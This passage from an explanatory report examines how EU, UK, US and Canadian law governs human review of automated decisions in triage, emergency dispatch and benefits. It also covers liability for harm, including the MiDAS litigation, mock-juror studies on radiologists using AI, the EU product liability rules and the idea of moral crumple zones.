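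The argument is strongest for individual decisions. Automation bias is easier to prove across a whole office, and a regulator could reasonably ask for results from tests that use planted errors or blind second decisions. The more serious objection is that awareness of the bias may not be enough, since a 20-hour AI course didn't protect physicians from planted errors.

The Act is also one-sided, because it doesn't mention under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. A cardiac-arrest alert that made dispatchers even more sceptical might satisfy Article 14 and still lead to deaths. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect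 lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

A deployer that does everything Articles 14 and 26 require could still breach the GDPR, because even a well-trained caseworker who knows about automation bias may base her refusals decisively on a score.

### The UK allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions.

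UK public bodies can now automate many more decisions, provided they don't use sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Disability benefit decisions depend on health data, so automating them still requires explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a public interest test.

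Shoosmiths points out that many agencies no longer need to involve a person before a decision for it to be lawful. The human check then comes on appeal, and many people never appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals. If a UK agency had a similar rate, nearly nine in ten of its automated refusals would get no human review.

The Act sets different standards for a human check. For most public bodies, the person's involvement in the decision has to be meaningful, but the Act doesn't use that word for the human intervention a claimant can request afterwards. The rules for law enforcement do require meaningful involvement when someone reconsiders a decision under a special exemption. For the intelligence services, a person need only have had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, so the caseworker who took eight seconds would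 meet this standard even if she hadn't read the file.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that human involvement in certain cases does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could require enough time and information for a proper review, or declare that a quick approval is enough.

Organisations seem to need more guidance. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator also spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. It says the employers didn't realise this. ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. A statutory code of practice should follow later in the year, according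 to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

Benefits law adds some protection. The Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make decisions, but the barristers' magazine Counsel argues that the Act presumes a human is responsible for them. Claimants are also entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances, and staff review those it flags. If their review is meaningful, the new data protection safeguards don't apply to the final decision. The department's own analysis found disparities by age, nationality, reported illness and couple status in who was referred and in the outcomes.

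### US and Canadian rules for federal agencies

The main US federal guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's health, safety or access to government services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

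OMB gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems. Agencies have to test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

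The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't bind state food assistance offices, county 911 centres or private hospitals. Among the US programmes described so far, WISeR is the most likely to fall under it, because the vendors review requests on Medicare's behalf. A patient probably couldn't enforce the memorandum in court and would have to rely on the programme's own appeal rules or on constitutional due process.

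Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score places it at one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review and explanation. The directive can cover federal benefits such as employment insurance, but provinces are responsible for most hospitals and social assistance.

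### Presence or quality

| Rule | In force for these uses | What it requires of the reviewer | What it offers the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Since 2018 | Authority, competence and more than a token role | Human intervention and a challenge, if the decision was solely automated |
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support | Notice and an explanation, even if a person decided |
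| UK data protection law | Since 5 February 2026 | Meaningful involvement | Information, human intervention and a challenge, if the decision was solely automated |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Minimum practices due by April 2026 | Training and suitable oversight | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
| Canada's directive | Since 2019 | A final decision by a person, at the higher levels | Notice, an explanation and information about how to challenge the decision |

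Canada's requirement for a final human decision and the UK's rule for the intelligence services test only whether a person was present. The GDPR and the UK's general rules also test whether the person could and did influence the outcome. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and M-25-21 requires testing before use, so both could lead an agency to measure how well its reviewers perform. But none of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch.

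A regulator could still use such measurements as evidence. If an agency said its human check was meaningful, the regulator could ask it to plant 100 obviously wrong refusals in a test queue. If caseworkers approved 94 of those refusals, the agency's claim would be very hard to believe. A good result would be less conclusive, because caseworkers may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

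A reviewer can miss many errors and still have more than a token role. A caseworker might speak to every claimant, think hard about each case and still make mistakes because employers gave her false records. Legally, she has made the decision, but the claimants still need an appeal that can correct her mistakes.

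## Who is liable when a decision causes harm

A caseworker can be the legal decision-maker without having to pay compensation for a wrong refusal. Being "responsible" for a decision can mean having the power to make it, having to explain it, facing discipline for it or having to pay for the harm. The table shows who usually has each kind of responsibility when a nurse under-triages a patient and when an agency wrongly stops someone's benefits. Details vary by country.

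| | Under-triaged patient | Wrongly stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | Triage nurse | Caseworker, or the software where the law allows it |
| Who must explain | Hospital, using the nurse's notes | Agency |
| Who can face discipline | Nurse, from her employer or licensing body | Caseworker, from her employer |
| Who may have to pay | Hospital or its insurer, sometimes the vendor | Agency, if the law lets the claimant sue it, sometimes the vendor |

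### Suing over a wrong triage level

Suppose the triage software suggests level 4 for the 60-year-old man with chest pain, the nurse agrees, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. To win a negligence claim, he has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent triage nurse, and that her mistake caused his injury. Hospital staff owe a duty to patients who come in for treatment, so the dispute will mostly be about the other two points.

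Assigning the wrong triage level isn't necessarily negligent. If the patient's pain was mild and his vital signs were normal, a competent nurse might also have chosen level 4. If he was grey and sweating, the software's suggestion would be a weak defence, because a competent nurse would have looked at him and noticed.

Even if the nurse was clearly careless, the claim may fail on causation. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients like him die with prompt treatment and 16 in 100 die after an hour's delay. The delay causes six of the 16 deaths, but the other 10 patients would have died anyway, so a family that has to prove that the delay probably caused the death will lose. Under that rule, a hospital could cause avoidable deaths for years without losing a case. Some US states let families claim for a lost chance of survival, but in England the House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott*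 (2005).

The man would normally sue the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence at work. He could also argue that the hospital itself was at fault because it had too few nurses on duty, never tested the tool on its own patients or chose a bad threshold. If the software put his risk of needing critical care at 4% and the hospital had set the threshold for level 2 at 5%, the software worked as the hospital had configured it. A claim against the vendor makes more sense if the 4% estimate was badly wrong, but the vendor holds the evidence about the model that he would need.

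Hospitals can also be liable for what non-clinical staff tell patients. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court ruled against the trust. A court would probably take the same view of a misleading waiting time displayed by software.

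### The nurse's double bind

If the nurse accepts the software's suggestion of level 4, the man's lawyer can ask why she trusted a computer over the sick man in front of her. If the software had suggested level 2 and she had chosen level 4, the lawyer could ask why she ignored the warning, and could use the software's log to prove that she saw it. The court is supposed to judge her by what she knew at the time, but everyone judging her knows about the heart attack.

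The way people assign blame could affect whether a clinician overrides the software. Suppose jurors would blame her for 75% of harmful overrides but only 50% of the times she wrongly followed the software. (Both figures are invented.) If she is 55% sure that the software is wrong, overriding it carries a 34% risk of blame (45% × 75%), while following it carries a 28% risk (55% × 50%). Assuming both mistakes would do the patient equal harm, overriding is better for the patient but riskier for her. She would need to be more than 60% sure that the software is wrong before overriding carried the lower risk of blame.

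### What mock jurors decided

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an early experiment, tested how potential jurors assign blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a drug dose to a physician and the patient was harmed. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Healthcare IT News reports that participants judged the decision against what most physicians, and a reasonable physician, would do in similar circumstances.

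Physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Those who rejected the advice also gave nonstandard care, so this comparison can't separate the effect of following AI from the effect of giving standard care. Physicians who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. This result is more informative because it suggests that the AI's recommendation cancelled the usual advantage of doing what other physicians do. Legal scholars had expected jurors to punish physicians for following unusual advice.

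In a study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

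Participants judged radiologists less harshly if they knew the AI's error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. That seems reasonable. A Copenhagen dispatcher who ignored a correct cardiac-arrest alert could point out that more than 80% of the alerts were false. A juror who didn't know that might assume the alerts were almost always right.

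*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same team, varied how the radiologist worked in a hypothetical malpractice case read by 282 participants. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. Nearly 75% of those who read that the radiologist reviewed the scan once thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read that the radiologist reviewed it twice. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The study didn't explore why people reacted this way, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They may have taken the second review as a sign of care.

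A triage nurse could get some of the same protection by entering her own triage level before she sees the software's, then reconsidering. This takes much less time than reading a scan twice. But the experiment measured blame for an identical mistake, so it isn't evidence that a second look prevents mistakes.

These results apply only loosely to triage. An expert can show jurors the bleed on a scan, but nobody can re-examine how the man looked when he reached the desk. Jurors might be more forgiving of a nurse who had two minutes and a full waiting room, or less forgiving because she could see the patient. The participants also read short written scenarios rather than hearing witnesses and deliberating as a jury, and most real claims settle before trial. In England, judges decide negligence claims against hospitals without a jury. The percentages probably won't carry over to triage, but the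 finding that a correct warning on record makes a missed diagnosis look worse is the most likely to.

### When the law protects agencies and call centres

If an agency stops a woman's food assistance by mistake, she may be unable to sue it for damages even if she can prove the mistake. An appeal can restore her benefit and recover the missed payments, but it doesn't normally compensate her for being evicted in the meantime.

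Governments have traditionally been immune from such claims unless they consent, usually by passing a law. Michigan's courts long applied this rule to the state, according to a 2024 federal ruling published by FindLaw. Laws that waive immunity often do so for ordinary accidents, such as a crash involving a government car, but not for policy choices. Choosing fraud software, or the threshold at which it acts, could well count as a policy choice. Immunity protects public money and stops judges from running agencies, but it also removes one reason for an agency to test software before using it on thousands of people.

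Many US states have laws that shield 911 centres and their staff from liability unless they were grossly negligent or worse. Some of these laws also cover companies that supply 911 services. Elsewhere, courts may reason that a service for the whole public owes no duty to any one caller unless something, such as a promise of help, creates a special relationship. In *Munich v. Skagit Emergency Communications Center* (2012), a call-taker in Washington State told a man that a deputy was on the way but had given his call too low a priority. A neighbour shot him dead before the deputy arrived. The state's Supreme Court let the claim against the centre proceed.

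English law is more favourable to patients once an ambulance service has accepted a call. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held the London ambulance service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack. If a voice agent promised a caller an ambulance and none came, an English or Washington court might treat the promise as the centre's own, but this is largely untested.

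### Who the MiDAS claimants could sue

People accused of fraud by Michigan's MiDAS system sued the state unemployment agency in state court and its officials and contractors in federal court. They had to split the claims because federal civil rights law lets people seek damages from individuals and companies that violate constitutional rights on a state's behalf, but not from the state itself.

#### The agency

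The main ruling on the agency is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and hadn't misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

The court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violating Michigan's constitution. It made exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or where another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The agency had argued that unemployment law already gave claimants other remedies. The majority replied that those remedies didn't address the claimants' complaint, which was about how the agency took their property. According to the Institute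 for Justice's *Michigan*, the court held in a separate opinion that governmental immunity is no defence to such claims.

The majority also made the state liable when its staff violate the constitution, even if they aren't following an official policy. An agency therefore can't avoid liability by blaming a wrongful seizure on one employee's mistake. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature should create a right to damages and that the majority had left the limits of this right unclear.

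The ruling let the case proceed on the claimants' allegations, and the state later settled. It didn't help a third claimant, Karl Williams, whom an earlier decision had excluded because he sued more than six months after first losing property. It also doesn't help people in other states or those with claims against the federal government. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) points out that the US Supreme Court had all but closed the equivalent federal route weeks before the ruling.

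#### The officials

In 2021, federal judge David Lawson dismissed the claims against three managers who hadn't shaped the policies or forms at issue, one of whom had no power to stop collections. Lawson allowed claims against two senior officials. Sharon Moffet-Massey had run the agency, and her name was on the forms. Stephen Geskey had led the policy unit, although he testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had listened.

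The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2023, holding that both officials had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The agency hadn't cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four remaining claimants. It had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took their money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unconstitutional. The court didn't decide whether the notices were good enough. Qualified immunity therefore protects officials most when an agency does something new, as it often does when it automates decisions.

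#### The contractors

CSG, which managed the project, and FAST, which built the software, argued that the agency had made the decisions that caused the harm. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against them. CSG had recommended spreading a claimant's wages evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied reliable figures, and had helped write the specification for a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention".

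FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that this defence protects companies that relied on the law as it stood, and that following a customer's orders doesn't qualify. Michigan law already required the agency to have representatives examine claims. FAST had also promised in its contract that the system would comply with state and federal law, so it couldn't leave compliance entirely to the agency.

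Lawson's reasoning could matter a great deal for AI recommendations. He compared CSG with a probation department that had recommended a treatment programme with religious content. A court held the department liable even though a judge made the final decision, because it was natural for the judge to adopt the department's advice. By the same logic, a caseworker's approval of a vendor's recommendation doesn't by itself protect the vendor from liability if that approval was foreseeable.

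The ruling established only that a jury could find the contractors liable, and the claims against them were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023. Both contractors had worked unusually closely with the state. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that CSG's employees worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses and led joint teams. A company doesn't count as acting for the state merely because it has public contracts, so a vendor that sells the same standard software to 50 agencies would be harder to sue this way.

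Federal contractors have further defences. *The Sovereign Shield* (Elengold and Glater, 2021) describes three legal doctrines that private companies use to claim the federal government's protection from liability, regulation and oversight. The companies that review requests for Medicare's WISeR trial might try to use these doctrines if a patient sued them.

### Contracts that pass the risk to the deployer

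A vendor can also use its contract to limit what it pays. Common terms cap its liability at a year's fees, describe the software as decision support that never replaces professional judgement, and require the customer to cover claims by third parties. In a 2009 article in JAMA, Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticised "hold harmless" clauses that protected health software vendors even when their products had contributed to harm.

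Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a triage tool, and a fault in the tool leads to a $3 million award against the hospital. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $2.8 million itself. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. But if the hospital also agreed to cover third-party claims against the vendor, it may have to pay even when the patient sues the vendor.

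Vendors can reasonably defend some of these terms, because they don't control how many nurses are on duty or whether anyone reads the alerts, and unlimited liability could make the software unaffordable. These are good reasons to exclude liability for harm caused by understaffing, but poor reasons to exclude it for harm caused by a broken model. A hospital can negotiate for a promise like FAST's, error rates measured on its own patients, and prompt warning of faults found at other hospitals.

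### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured patients a stronger claim against vendors, and a vendor's contract with the hospital can't remove that claim. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

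A product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A triage tool isn't defective just because it missed one heart attack, since no tool catches them all. The man with chest pain would have a better case if the tool missed far more heart attacks than the vendor had claimed, or if an update had made it worse.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the same presumption applies if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent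 that kind of harm. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions.

The directive offers much less to the woman whose benefits stopped. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, whereas she has mainly lost money. In the EU, she may instead be able to claim compensation under the GDPR if the agency broke data protection law.

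A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* lists software updates and reconfigurations as possible modifications. A hospital probably avoids this liability if it only picks a threshold from the vendor's settings, but it may not if it retrains the model on its own patients' data.

#### Which products and countries

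The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the start a day earlier, though some summaries say "after 9 December". A triage tool already in use by then stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

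Countries had to write the directive into national law by the same date, and many were running late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland still hadn't published a draft, although the government had said it would meet the deadline. An EU directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that is late may have to sue a vendor under the old national law.

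A vendor can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to exclude that defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. If a model fails in a way that no available test would have revealed, the outcome could therefore depend on which country's law applies.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims that depend on someone's fault. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs most negligence claims against a hospital or agency.

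The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report in late 2027.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control, while the system and its makers escape most of it. The operator protects them as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by collapsing in a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to think an open valve had closed.

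A triage nurse who has two minutes to check a score, and can't see how it was calculated, is in a similar position. But the hospital usually pays for her negligence, and in the MiDAS litigation the judge dismissed the claims against the managers who had the least control. Front-line staff are probably at greater risk in disciplinary and criminal cases, where an employer can't take the punishment for them.

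In 2015, an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had made serious mistakes, but the hospital was short of doctors that day and a computer failure had delayed test results. The High Court ordered her removal from the medical register in January 2018, and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision that August.

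The main objection to Elish's view is that people may take less care if they can always blame the system. Evidence that accountability reduces automation bias supports this objection. Operators are also sometimes at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges even though federal investigators had criticised its safety oversight. It was fair to blame her for not watching the road, but Uber had also designed a job in which she had to stay alert for hours while the car did the driving.

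No-fault compensation can coexist with professional discipline. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme since 1974 that covers many injuries from medical treatment. Patients can receive compensation without proving negligence and generally can't sue for it, but nurses and doctors still answer to professional bodies. It is hard to tell how the scheme affects the care nurses and doctors take, since New Zealand's health system differs from others in many ways.

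### Giving each task an owner

A fairer rule than "the human is responsible" would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The nurse should answer for whether she looked at the patient and acted sensibly on what she saw. The hospital should answer for her workload and the threshold, and the vendor for the accuracy of its claims and for defects in the model.

Matheson advises companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act on a problem. Deployers could do the same before a tool goes live and name a person for each task. The division below synthesizes the evidence and rulings but is not a legal requirement, and job titles will vary.

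| Task | Hospital | Emergency call centre | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Chief medical officer | Medical director | Head of benefits policy |
| Overriding a recommendation | Triage nurse | Dispatcher | Caseworker |
| Monitoring errors | Patient safety lead | Quality manager | Head of quality assurance |
| Deciding an appeal | Clinician from another team | Shift supervisor, during the call | Independent hearing officer |
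| Shutting the system down | Nurse in charge of the shift | Shift supervisor | Duty operations manager |
| Arranging compensation | Chief executive, through the insurer | Head of the responsible authority | Agency director |
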